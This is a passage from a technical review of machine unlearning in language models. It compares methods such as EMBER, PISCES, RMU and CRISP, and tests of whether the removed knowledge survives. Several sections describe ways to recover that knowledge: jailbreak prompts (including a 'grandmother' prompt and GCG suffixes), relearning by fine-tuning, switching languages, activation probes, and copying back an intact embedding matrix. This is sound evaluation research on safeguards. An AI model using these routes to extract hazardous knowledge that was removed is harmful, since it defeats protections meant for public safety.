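| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
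| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU are too close to separate on the first three measures. They differ in the relearning test, where the RMU-edited model recovered nearly all its answers and the PISCES-edited model recovered about two thirds. On Gemma, PISCES was also more selective. MEMIT matched PISCES's relearning score there, but damaged the model enough to cut its MMLU score by more than 40%. A low score after relearning can therefore come from general damage, so it means little unless the rest of the model still works.

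### EMBER: removing a concept from the token embeddings

PISCES, CRISP and RMU leave the token embeddings unchanged, so the model still starts from the original embeddings for "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore". In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that this helps the knowledge return. Their method, EMBER (embedding erasure), edits the embeddings and can be combined with an edit to other layers.

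EMBER begins with 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 from Wikipedia at large. It collects the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences as the columns of a matrix *A* and looks for two smaller matrices such that

*A* ≈ *ZY*

Each column *z*ᵢ of *Z* is a feature. The entry *Y*ᵢₜ is the amount of feature *i* in the embedding of token *t*. Suslik and colleagues use 100 features for Gemma 2 2B and 200 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings are longer. The program alternates between finding the best *Z* for the current *Y* and the best *Y* for the current *Z*. After each update of *Y*, it sets all but the largest 1% of each feature's entries to zero, so each feature has to describe a small group of tokens. For Harry Potter on Gemma, one group includes "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore", "Voldemort" and "Hermione".

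To select features, EMBER computes

ρᵢ = (mean of |*Y*ᵢₜ| over concept tokens) / (mean of |*Y*ᵢₜ| over neutral tokens)

Concept tokens occur only in the sentences about the concept, and neutral tokens occur only in the general sentences. Suppose there are 400 concept tokens, with entries for a feature that add up to 20, and 800 neutral tokens, with entries that add up to 8. The means are 0.05 and 0.01, so ρ is 5. EMBER keeps features with a ρ above 2 and passes them to a language model. The language model first describes what a feature's tokens have in common, without being given the target concept, because otherwise it might connect any mention of magic with Harry Potter. It then judges whether the description fits the concept. On average, 1.7 features per concept pass both tests on Gemma and 2.6 on Llama. Harry Potter has one on each model.

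The edit subtracts the selected features from the embedding *e*ₜ of each concept token that contains them:

*e*ₜ′ = *e*ₜ − δ ∑ *Y*ᵢₜ*z*ᵢ

The sum runs over the selected features, and δ sets the strength. If "Hogwarts" had the embedding (5, 2), and the Potter feature contributed (3, 0) of it, δ = 1 would leave (2, 2). With δ = 10, the result would be (−25, 2), which points strongly away from the Potter feature. Suslik and colleagues chose δ separately for each concept, from values between 0.5 and 200. On Gemma, the effect grew quickly until δ reached about 50, and on Llama it levelled off between 50 and 100. Subtracting only the features' own contribution (δ = 1) was usually too little, as Farrell and colleagues had found with activations.

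For the MLP layers, the team built a companion edit called SNMF, after the semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation it uses. SNMF factorises the activations inside each layer, finds features of the concept in a similar way and applies directional ablation to both *W*₁ and *W*₂. Changing *W*₁ weakens the layer's response to the concept, and changing *W*₂ weakens what the layer then adds. The full method combines SNMF with EMBER.

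### How well EMBER suppresses a concept

Suslik and colleagues tested these edits on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 18 concepts, including the 11 from the PISCES experiments and others such as the Second World War, Halloween and heroin. They asked 50 questions about each concept, once with four answer options and once with none, and chose all settings by multiple-choice performance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and "Similar" is the multiple-choice score on neighbouring subjects.

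| Edit | Gemma: multiple choice | Gemma: open-ended | Gemma: similar | Llama: multiple choice | Llama: open-ended | Llama: similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 52.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 67.1 | 92.4 |
| Noise | 62.2 | 30.7 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 47.4 | 90.6 |
| Mean | 62.8 | 29.6 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 40.9 | 88.4 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 25.3 | 86.4 | 45.8 | 35.8 | 85.4 |
| SNMF | 43.7 | 12.9 | 69.9 | 43.8 | 10.7 | 75.1 |
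| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7 | 9.7 | 77.8 | 29.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 2.1 | 70.9 | 36.9 | 4.8 | 76.6 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 | 10.1 | 82.0 | 26.9 | 10.8 | 79.2 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 7.3 | 72.4 | 22.8 | 4.2 | 78.0 |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9 | 12.0 | 80.8 | 22.2 | 8.1 | 81.6 |

Adding EMBER lowered the multiple-choice score by 8.1 points on average and improved the score on similar subjects in every case, but open-ended scores for CRISP and RMU rose slightly. This is probably because Suslik and colleagues retuned each combination. When EMBER provides part of the effect, tuning can select a weaker version of the other edit, which harms similar subjects less but leaves the model able to answer a few more questions.

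The harm to similar subjects is much larger in open-ended questions than the table shows. On Llama, RMU reduced open-ended accuracy on these subjects from 79.3% to 44.9%, and CRISP reduced it to 43.4%. With EMBER added, the scores were about 56%. Even with the better methods, a model edited to forget one concept lost between a quarter and nearly half of its correct answers about similar ones.

The "noise" and "mean" controls edit the same tokens as EMBER. "Noise" adds a random vector to each token's embedding, scaled to the size of EMBER's edit to that token. "Mean" replaces each embedding with the average for the whole vocabulary. Both had much weaker effects than EMBER, especially on Llama. Suslik and colleagues conclude that the direction of the edit matters, and that EMBER succeeds because it removes the part of the embedding specific to the concept.

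The comparison with the mean control supports a somewhat different reading, in which part of EMBER's effect comes from what it adds to the embeddings. The control gives every edited token the same average embedding, which deletes everything that distinguished those tokens from one another, including whatever they carried about the concept. Llama still answered 69.6% of the questions correctly, presumably by relying on the other words. EMBER deletes less but lowers the score more, so its additional effect must come from the signal it adds, which at a large δ is strong and points away from the concept.

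### Accuracy after relearning

For the relearning test, Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model for two passes on paragraphs about the concept that contained no direct answers to the test questions, then repeated the multiple-choice test. On Llama, scores rose from 23% to 70% for the model edited with RMU and from 37% to 76% for the one edited with CRISP. With EMBER added, the two reached only 47% and 52%. The full method, SNMF with EMBER, rose 6 points, from 29% to 35%. It also rose 6 points on Gemma, but it started higher there and ended at about 44%, close to the 42% for CRISP with EMBER and the 47% for RMU with EMBER. Without EMBER, CRISP and RMU reached 55% and 56% on Gemma.

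The advantage held when Suslik and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds on five concepts. Adding EMBER lowered accuracy after relearning for every method on both models.

The same repetitions give a reason to doubt that the knowledge was gone. EMBER alone changes no MLP weights, yet Llama edited with EMBER alone scored 52.6% after relearning, compared with 67.9% for RMU alone. If the MLP layers hold much of what the model knows about Harry Potter, most of that knowledge must still be in the model edited only by EMBER. The training paragraphs may have failed to bring it back because they contain the words whose embeddings EMBER had distorted. This may also partly explain the results of the combined edits, though SNMF does change the MLP layers and makes relearning harder still.

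Suslik and colleagues did not compare the edited models with retain-only models, so it is unclear what a model that had never learned about the concept would score after the same training, or how far 35% is above that score.

Gemma uses the same embedding matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. EMBER edits only the input copy, because even small changes to the output copy severely damaged the model's writing. Suslik and colleagues point out that an attacker who holds the weights could therefore undo the edit by copying the intact matrix back. They add that most modern language models use two different matrices, which would rule out this simple reversal.

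### Damage to words specific to the concept

An edit to the embedding of "Harry" might affect answers about Prince Harry. To check for this, Suslik and colleagues had a language model write a prompt using each edited token in an unrelated sense, such as "Tell me about Prince Harry". The same language model then compared the answers before and after the edit, and classed each new answer as consistent with the old one, coherent but different in substance, or incoherent.

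They also scored how specific each token was to the concept using TF-IDF, which is high for words common in one document and rare in others. Incoherent answers were concentrated among high-scoring tokens. After the Harry Potter concept was removed, Gemma still described Prince Harry correctly, but when asked "Who is the main character in Harry Potter?", it asked for more context.

The damage extended to words much broader than "Hogwarts". After the full method had removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it defined romance as a musical style instead of an emotion and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. When CRISP with EMBER was used to remove Halloween from Gemma, the model discussed the letter "A" when asked to explain the concept of a ghost. Part of the problem may be that EMBER labels a word as a concept token if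 it is missing from 300 general sentences, as many ordinary words will be.

Suslik and colleagues note that the other methods, which edit no embeddings, also produced incoherent answers about such words. EMBER edits few tokens, at most 86 on Gemma and 174 on Llama. Scores on general instructions hardly fell, but those instructions seldom contain the edited words, so this test would miss most of the damage.

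### Why two teams rate PISCES differently

Gur-Arieh and colleagues present PISCES as a way to remove knowledge, and in their tests it was the best method overall. Suslik and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PISCES, left it out of their main results because, they say, it mainly stops a model from producing answers. They report its scores separately for eight concepts. With settings chosen for multiple choice, PISCES reduced Llama's open-ended score from 74.5% to 5.3%, but reduced its multiple-choice score only from 86.2% to 51.5%.

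The gap was wider when they chose the settings for open-ended questions, which were the only kind of question about the concept in the original tests. The table gives the results on Llama for the same eight concepts.

| Edit | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 86.2 |
| PISCES | 11.0 | 76.0 |
| PISCES + EMBER | 6.8 | 44.0 |
| SNMF | 10.0 | 65.3 |
| CRISP | 13.8 | 61.0 |
| RMU | 3.5 | 24.2 |

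After PISCES, the model rarely produced a correct answer, but it recognised the correct one in about three quarters of the questions. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the earlier experiments did not include multiple-choice questions about the removed concept. Both sets of results support the claim that PISCES stops the model from stating what it knows, but the later ones count against the claim that the knowledge is gone.

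The design of PISCES helps explain this. It selects features by the words they make the model more or less likely to produce, then reverses their effect. Recognising an answer already given in the prompt may depend on other features. SNMF and CRISP had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

Llama edited with RMU recovered to 70% after relearning in the main experiment, so RMU's low score in both columns does not show that it removed the knowledge when other methods did not. Scrambled activations can stop a model from choosing an answer as well as from producing one.

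### Dependence on the dictionary and the concept

All these methods can remove only what their dictionaries represent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated how clearly each feature that PISCES used on Gemma matched its concept. The better the match, the lower the model's accuracy on the concept after the edit, with a correlation of −0.72 across the 11 concepts. PISCES worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features, and less well for uranium, whose features were unclear. Removing concepts with many selected features also tended to lower the MMLU score more, probably because errors from rewriting the columns accumulated.

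A feature's label can also mislead someone editing a model. On Gemma, CRISP selected one feature that a public database labels as relating to flowers and another that it labels as relating to financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues looked at the texts that activated these features and found that the first also responds to passages about viral replication, and the second to passages about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing either feature could affect the model's output on flowers or finance as well as on biological weapons.

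The results of editing the embeddings depended heavily on the choice of dictionary. When Suslik and colleagues replaced their own factorisation with a published sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma's activations, they found features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, the autoencoder offered themes such as magic and witchcraft, whereas the factorisation had found the names of characters and places. Autoencoders that the team trained on the embeddings covered nearly all the concepts but still suppressed them much less than the factorisation did. They attribute this to a lack of data, since an autoencoder needs many varied examples and a vocabulary provides only one embedding per token.

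Their own method, EMBER, was also sensitive to the number of features. Doubling it from 200 to 400 on Llama raised the score on eight concepts after the edit from 28.3% to 54.3%. The model's other abilities changed little, so the wrong setting mainly weakened the edit.

The 18 concepts also suit a method that edits words. Golf, baseball and Harry Potter each have a Wikipedia page and a distinctive vocabulary. Much of the expert knowledge behind the WMDP questions is about how technical terms relate to each other, and those terms also appear in harmless research. Suslik and colleagues did not test EMBER on WMDP. They acknowledge that very narrow or rare concepts may not have usable features in the embeddings, and that editing English tokens would not suppress a concept reached through another language. They tested EMBER on small models, with 2 and 8 billion weights, and the experiments with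 DSG, CRISP and PISCES also used small models. Those three methods also need an autoencoder trained for the model being edited, which adds considerably to the computation required.

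## Tests by questioning: other wordings, languages and related facts

Most of the scores so far come from English questions about the facts that an editor tried to remove. A user can also rephrase the question, switch to another language or ask about something that depends on the fact. Testers can do the same without access to the model's activations or weights.

### Eight tests of the Harry Potter edit

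Eldan and Russinovich judged their edit partly by a familiarity score. They gave the model the openings of passages about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 graded how much each continuation revealed about the books. A continuation scored 1 for a detail unique to the books, 0.2 for a typical theme such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The edit lowered the average score by 77%, to 0.09.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, put the edited model through eight further tests. The edit held up fairly well when they measured familiarity. With prompts in Spanish and Russian, the edited model still scored below the original, but the original did so poorly in those languages that the comparison is weak. A model with a lower average score can also still give some correct answers, such as the Russian one about Harry Potter described earlier. Jailbreak prompts,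 including one in which the user says their grandmother used to read the books aloud, raised the edited model's score modestly. Its score also rose when a summary of the series came before the prompt, but even a model that had never seen the books could copy names from a summary. Telling the original Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its familiarity less than the edit did.

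The edit was much less effective when Lynch and colleagues switched to 1,239 trivia questions. The edited model scored close to the original when given two answer options, and higher than the original on short-answer questions.

Eldan and Russinovich trained the model to replace the books' vocabulary with generic words, and the familiarity score largely measures that vocabulary. Lynch and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that a model can choose between A and B without using any of it. There are probably other reasons, because many short answers presumably require a name from the books.

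### The same facts in four formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied the effect of question format in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. They edited models to forget 200 well-known people, then tested the models with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and direct questions that the model had to answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions covered the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the character-by-character questions covered the same facts as the ordinary direct questions.

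The table shows how far each edit reduced the probability of the right answer on Llama 3 8B Instruct, as a percentage of its original value. Gradient ascent, like NPO, trains the model to make ordinary text about the person less likely. Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the person with "I don't know", and DPO teaches it to prefer that kind of reply to its original answer. ROCR is Ye and colleagues' own method.

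| Edit | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | By character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| Refusal training | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| ROCR | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 |

Refusal training more than halved the probability of the right answer to a direct question, but only reduced it from 71.5% to 67.4% in multiple choice. That drop of about four points is small even allowing for guessing, which limits how far multiple-choice scores can fall. If there were four options, the probability could have fallen by about 46 points before reaching chance.

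An edited model can fail to produce an answer but still recognise it, because training acts on particular tokens. For example, an edit may make the model unlikely to reply "1947" when asked what year Stephen King was born. In a multiple-choice question, "1947" is already in the prompt, and the model only has to reply "A", a token whose probability the edit never lowered.

Refusal training can also leave the order of the possible answers unchanged. Suppose a model originally gives "1947", the right answer, a probability of 0.50 and three other years 0.01 each. After the edit, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.90, and every other answer has a tenth of its former probability. The user sees a refusal because 1947 is now at only 0.05. But 1947 is still 50 times as likely as any of the other years, so the model will choose it when a question forces a choice among the four. The tests of EMBER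 and PISCES in two formats showed a similar difference between formats.

ROCR (rank-one concept redirection) tries to avoid the problem by editing the concept instead of the answers. Like ROME, it changes *W*₂ in one MLP layer by a rank-one matrix, so that the model processes the name "Stephen King" as if it were another name, such as "Donald Trump". To protect other subjects, ROCR confines the change to directions that activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries do not use. On Llama, it had the largest effect in every format, but the right multiple-choice answer still had a probability of 54.0%. Because ROCR redirects the name without deleting the facts, a question that describes King without naming him might still elicit them.

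Changing the prompt can greatly affect results for other edits too. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy by up to 1,750% on models edited with RMU or an older method, LLMU. The largest rise multiplies the score by 18.5, so the starting score must have been below about 5.4%. If the questions had four options, that is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model may have been failing to give valid answers until the prompt changed.

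### Facts taught in one language and removed in another

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish to study transfer between languages. The researchers taught a model about TOFU's invented authors in one language, then used DPO in one of the five languages to make it refuse questions about two of those authors. Another model checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

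The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, questioned in the language in which it had learned the facts. The last five columns show how many points the score changed after an edit in each language.

| Facts taught in | Score before | English edit | Chinese edit | German edit | Russian edit | Turkish edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
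| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Edits made in the same language as the facts almost always worked. An English edit removed about half the score for facts taught in German or Turkish, but only a tenth for facts taught in Russian and nothing for facts taught in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script and a family. They also say it transfers more strongly from languages common in pretraining, such as English and Chinese. The table supports this for English, but Chinese edits were always among the two weakest cross-language edits. Some of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

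The model scored only 11% when asked in English about authors it had learned of in Turkish, yet the English edit had a large effect on its Turkish answers. An experiment on the models before the edit suggests why. When the model had learned the facts in English, it scored 11% on German questions, but instructing it to reply in English raised the score by 61 points. The model could therefore access the facts from German questions but could not express the answers in German. Language pairs with larger gains of this kind also tended to show more transfer of forgetting (a correlation of 0.50).

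Xiang and colleagues then compared activations before and after the edit. Most of the change was in the late layers, where the model prepares its answer in a particular language. In the early and middle layers, a question and its translation still produced similar activations. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the edit suppresses the answer and leaves the knowledge largely intact, but they caution that similar activations do not prove that the model is retrieving the same facts. Another of their analyses fits this explanation less well, because activations on Chinese questions after the edit clustered separately from those before it as early as layer 10.

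Stronger evidence comes from reversing the edit. Xiang and colleagues removed other authors from a copy of the model and measured how this changed its activations on English questions. They then subtracted that change from the edited model's activations while it answered questions about the original two authors. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, with some recovery in every language. The change came from removing other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing facts. Subtracting random changes of the same size had much weaker effects.

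These are worst-case estimates, because the researchers chose the strength of the change using the forgotten questions themselves. An attacker would also need access to the activations. As with other results on TOFU, these may not hold for knowledge from pretraining.

### Questions that depend on the missing fact

A multi-hop question requires a model to combine several facts. To answer "Where was Tesla's CEO born?", for example, the model must know that the CEO is Elon Musk and that he was born in Pretoria. If an edit has removed the first fact, the model should no longer be able to answer.

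*Breaking Chains* (2024) tested this with multi-hop questions that relied on chains of two to four facts, usually with one removed. Choi, Park and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with NPO while training it on retained facts. The share of removed facts for which the model ranked the right answer first fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. If each multi-hop answer had depended on its removed fact, accuracy on those questions should have fallen by about as much, from 98.1% to 66%. It fell only to 90.0%, and accuracy also fell by about three points on multi-hop questions that should have been unaffected.

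On a smaller model, Phi-3.5 Mini, accuracy on the removed facts fell from 89.1% to 36.6%, while accuracy on the multi-hop questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. The model may still be able to use a removed fact as an intermediate step, or it may have a shortcut, such as a direct association between Tesla's CEO and Pretoria from texts that mention both. Choi and colleagues propose splitting each question into steps and refusing to answer if the edited model's answer to any step is uncertain. This would filter the output without changing the weights.

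In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six kinds of indirect question. For Harry Potter, one kind might use an alias ("Which school did the Boy Who Lived attend?") and another elimination ("Which of Harry's two best friends is not Ron?"). They tested six methods on three models and measured how much of the original accuracy each edit removed.

The hardest kind of question to suppress varied. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gradient ascent removed 72% of accuracy on direct questions and 33% on elimination questions, while RMU removed 22% on direct questions and 81% on elimination questions. One recent method raised accuracy by 44% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. A tester who used only direct questions and simple chains could therefore overrate one edit and underrate another.

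### Losing a fact and losing everything that implies it

A model that has completely lost a fact may still be able to infer it from related facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example from Harry Potter in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define a target that rules this out. Let *K* be the set of facts the model knows, *U* the facts an edit removes, and *R* a set of rules, such as "two people with the same father are siblings". Let Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*) be the set of everything that the remaining facts and the rules imply, including the remaining facts themselves. The edit achieves deep unlearning of a fact *k* if

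*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

One study tested four editing methods on four language models, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules for deducing some facts from others. The methods could remove a single fact without harming others. But when the goal was to make that fact impossible to deduce, they either left some of the facts that implied it or removed more than 20% of the unrelated ones.

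There is usually more than one way to prevent a deduction. Wang and colleagues look for the cheapest. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for chains of facts that imply the target, checks them, and removes a set of facts that breaks every chain it found. To limit the damage, it chooses the set with the lowest total confidence, on the assumption that facts the model holds less confidently cost less to lose. Suppose the model has these confidences:

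- Arthur is Ron's father: 0.9
- Arthur is Ginny's father: 0.6
- Molly is Ron's mother: 0.8
- Molly is Ginny's mother: 0.7

Either parent is enough to show that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so the edit must break both chains. The option with the lowest total penalty (0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3) is to make the model also forget who Ginny's parents are. If the model knows that Fred is a brother to both Ron and Ginny, it must forget one of those two facts as well.

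Wang and colleagues report that DUMIC prevents reconstruction much better than removing the target fact alone, and does less harm than removing every supporting fact. But it can break only the chains it finds, and they acknowledge that a single search may miss some.

Deep unlearning is a different goal from matching a model trained only on the retained data. If the forget set contains only the statement that Ron and Ginny are siblings, a model trained without it will still learn who their father is and can deduce that they are siblings. An edited model that makes the same deduction can still meet the second goal, but it has failed if the purpose was to keep the fact from users. For dangerous knowledge in biology, preventing every deduction could mean removing much ordinary biology.

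*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that a model can infer a withheld fact even when no single training text states it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Without examples or written reasoning in the prompt, the model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions. In another, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Such inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models, but they are a further reason why a retain-only model may still contain knowledge that was left out of its training data.

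### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Lynch and colleagues also measured the Harry Potter edit's effect on five related subjects. The model became less familiar with four of them, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. Less familiarity with the films counts as damage only if the editor defines the concept to exclude them, but knowledge of English mythology should clearly have survived.

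The format of the questions affects this measurement too. After refusal training in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the probability of right answers about people the model was supposed to remember fell by 48% on direct questions but only 5% on multiple-choice questions. The model had partly learned to refuse questions in general. Its scores barely changed on MMLU, which is multiple choice, but dropped significantly on TriviaQA, which has open questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise argues that MMLU does not fully capture the damage done by methods such as NPO.

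Questions about knowledge the model should keep can also show that an apparent success is just general damage. When Mistral-7B had to spell out answers character by character, NPO reduced the probability of the answers it was meant to remove by 80%, but it also reduced the probability of those it was meant to keep by 72%.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research showing that edits can turn words from the forget set into triggers for worse answers, even when the question is harmless. That would be unsurprising with RMU, which in effect trains a model to detect the forgotten subject. To find this damage, testers need questions close to the edge of that subject, so *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds a set of "boundary" questions.

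### What an answer can prove

A correct answer to an open question shows that the knowledge remains, unless the prompt supplied the answer or the model could have guessed it or deduced it from knowledge it was meant to keep. Multiple-choice questions require more care because lucky guesses add up when testers try many prompts. Ten independent guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time, so if testers counted a question as recovered whenever any of ten prompts worked, a model with no knowledge could appear to have kept nearly all of it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* largely avoids this problem by using the highest overall accuracy of any single jailbreak method.

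A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that an edit has removed the knowledge. Qian and colleagues took questions that edited models had answered wrongly and asked them again, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Llama edited with gradient ascent then answered 42% of the single-fact questions and 56% of the multi-hop questions correctly. A few of these answers may have been lucky, but for many questions the right answer must still have had a substantial probability just below the top choice.

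## Tests inside the edited model: what its activations and weights still hold

Asking an edited model questions reveals only the knowledge that some prompt brings out. Someone with access to the model's internals can look for the rest directly, by examining its weights and activations or by changing them and observing the effect on its output.

### What edits do to the columns that encode a concept

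Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, built the ConceptVectors benchmark from MLP columns like the Harry Potter one described earlier. It covers 285 concepts, each with a column that passed their noise test. The chat version of Llama 2 7B has 105 of these columns, between layers 12 and 27, and OLMo 7B has 180, between layers 8 and 28.

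After an edit, they compute the cosine between each column and its original version. They also use both versions to score the tokens in the vocabulary, list the top-scoring tokens for each, and divide the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. If each list has 200 tokens, the length used in their search, and 199 appear on both, the overlap is 199/201, or about 0.99. Finally, they ask the edited model ten questions about the concept and use the BLEU score to measure how closely the wording of its answers matches the unedited model's, where 1 means identical.

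The table gives results for Llama. The version of MEMIT used here aims to make the model as uncertain as possible about the answer. For the last row, Hong and colleagues directly damaged the concept's column of weights.

| Edit | Token overlap | Cosine | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
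| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Direct damage | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

GradDiff, DPO and NPO greatly changed the model's answers but replaced only one or two of the top 200 tokens. After these edits, the top tokens for the Harry Potter column still included "Hog" and "wand". Results on OLMo were similar, with overlaps of about 0.96 to 0.97. Hong and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress the use of the knowledge without erasing it.

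Answers about other concepts changed almost as much, so the low BLEU scores do not show that these edits were selective. RMU's result may also depend partly on where it edits. Its original recipe for a model of this size changes layers 5 to 7, and an edit confined to those layers cannot alter a column in layer 12 or later. A strengthened version of RMU lowered the overlap to 0.722.

An intact column doesn't prove that the model can still use it, since earlier layers may no longer respond to the concept. But someone could still reconnect the column, and a model that had never learned about Harry Potter would presumably not have it. Hong and colleagues therefore treat a change in the column as necessary for removal, but not sufficient.

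### Damaging a column directly

Damaging the column directly left about 22 of the top 200 tokens in place. It reduced the match between old and new answers about the concept to 0.532 on Llama and 0.331 on OLMo, while answers about other concepts scored 0.947 and 0.786. Damaging a random column left the answers almost unchanged. Even at 0.532, much of the original wording survived, which Hong and colleagues attribute to other weights that hold information about the concept.

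They then examined whether jailbreaks use the surviving columns. For ten concepts, they measured how strongly the MLP layer added the concept's column to its output while Llama answered questions. The average was 2.50 before any edit and 1.42 after DPO. Adding a string of characters found by GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks, raised the DPO-edited model's average to 2.92, above the unedited model's normal level. The same attack raised the unedited model's average to 4.02, so it increases the use of the column, which the edit left intact, whether or not the model has been edited.

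A jailbreak in a language with little training data instead lowered the column's use in every model tested. Hong and colleagues suggest that models partly rely on different columns in different languages. If so, erasing the English column might leave the others usable.

Direct damage also made jailbreaks less successful. On Llama, Hong and colleagues adjusted the strength of the damage so that answers about other concepts scored 0.7 to 0.8. Four handwritten jailbreaks then brought the match on the target concept to at most 0.05. After other edits that preserved unrelated answers equally well, the jailbreaks reached scores more than 0.4 higher. The difference was smaller on OLMo, where MEMIT, which changes about 44,000 columns, did better than direct damage, which changes one. These experiments used ten concepts chosen because their columns were unusually specific, so they show how well direct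 damage can work in favourable cases.

### Probes that write out the answer

An edit can stop a network from expressing a concept without changing the activations that carry it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, by Gao, Unal and colleagues, shows that changing only the last step of an image classifier, which turns activations into class scores, can reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero while preserving it on the others.

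Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for language models in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Let *W* be the table that turns the model's final activation into token scores. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 5 and 4. If the activation carries a fact along a direction *v* for which *Wv* is the same number for every token, the fact cannot affect the output through that direction.

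Let *S* be the fact, *R* the activation, *Z* the next token and *C* the text so far. Under the theorem's assumptions,

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*/τ²)

Here μ is the average strength along *v* for a given fact, *N* measures how much μ varies between facts, and τ² is the variance of the noise along *v*. The number ε measures how far *Wv* is from being the same for every token. If ε is 0, *N* is 3 and τ² is 1, the output contains no information about the fact, while the activation contains at least one bit. The theorem shows that an edit could hide a fact this way, but it doesn't show that real edits do.

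To test real edits, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes that generate text:

1. Divide the questions and answers about the forgotten material into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. At each layer, train a copy of the model's output table to predict the answers from the activations, while the rest of the model stays fixed.
3. Let the copy write answers to the test questions, and compare them with the answers from the model's normal output.

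The tests used TOFU, a set of news articles called MUSE-News, and WMDP biology questions rewritten without answer options. On all three, probes at some layers recovered more than appeared in the models' ordinary output. For one question about the news articles, the correct answer was 2005. A Llama 2 7B model edited with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 produced 2005.

RMU's results depended most on the kind of probe. On WMDP biology, RMU reduced the multiple-choice score to 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO, yet the generative probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model. Linear probes had done only slightly better than chance on models edited with RMU, so a probe that finds little may be the wrong kind to detect what the model still holds.

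A successful probe can also mislead, because it may learn the concept from its own training data. If TOFU's questions were split at random, about 16 of the 20 on each author went into training, and their answers may have contained book titles, places or themes that helped with the other four. A probe could learn to associate these with the author's name, even if the edited model retained nothing else about the author. Part of the gap between the probe and the model's output may also come from this training on the forgotten subject, which only the probe received.

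Reisizadeh and colleagues show that forgotten answers are easier to obtain after a little training on the activations, but not how much of this is due to knowledge that survived the edit. They do not report results for the same probes on a retain-only model, which would separate that knowledge from what the probes learned in training.

### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy called PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). It alternates between training probes to recover the forgotten text and training the model to make them fail:

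minimise *L*(forget) + α *L*(retain) − β *L*(probe)

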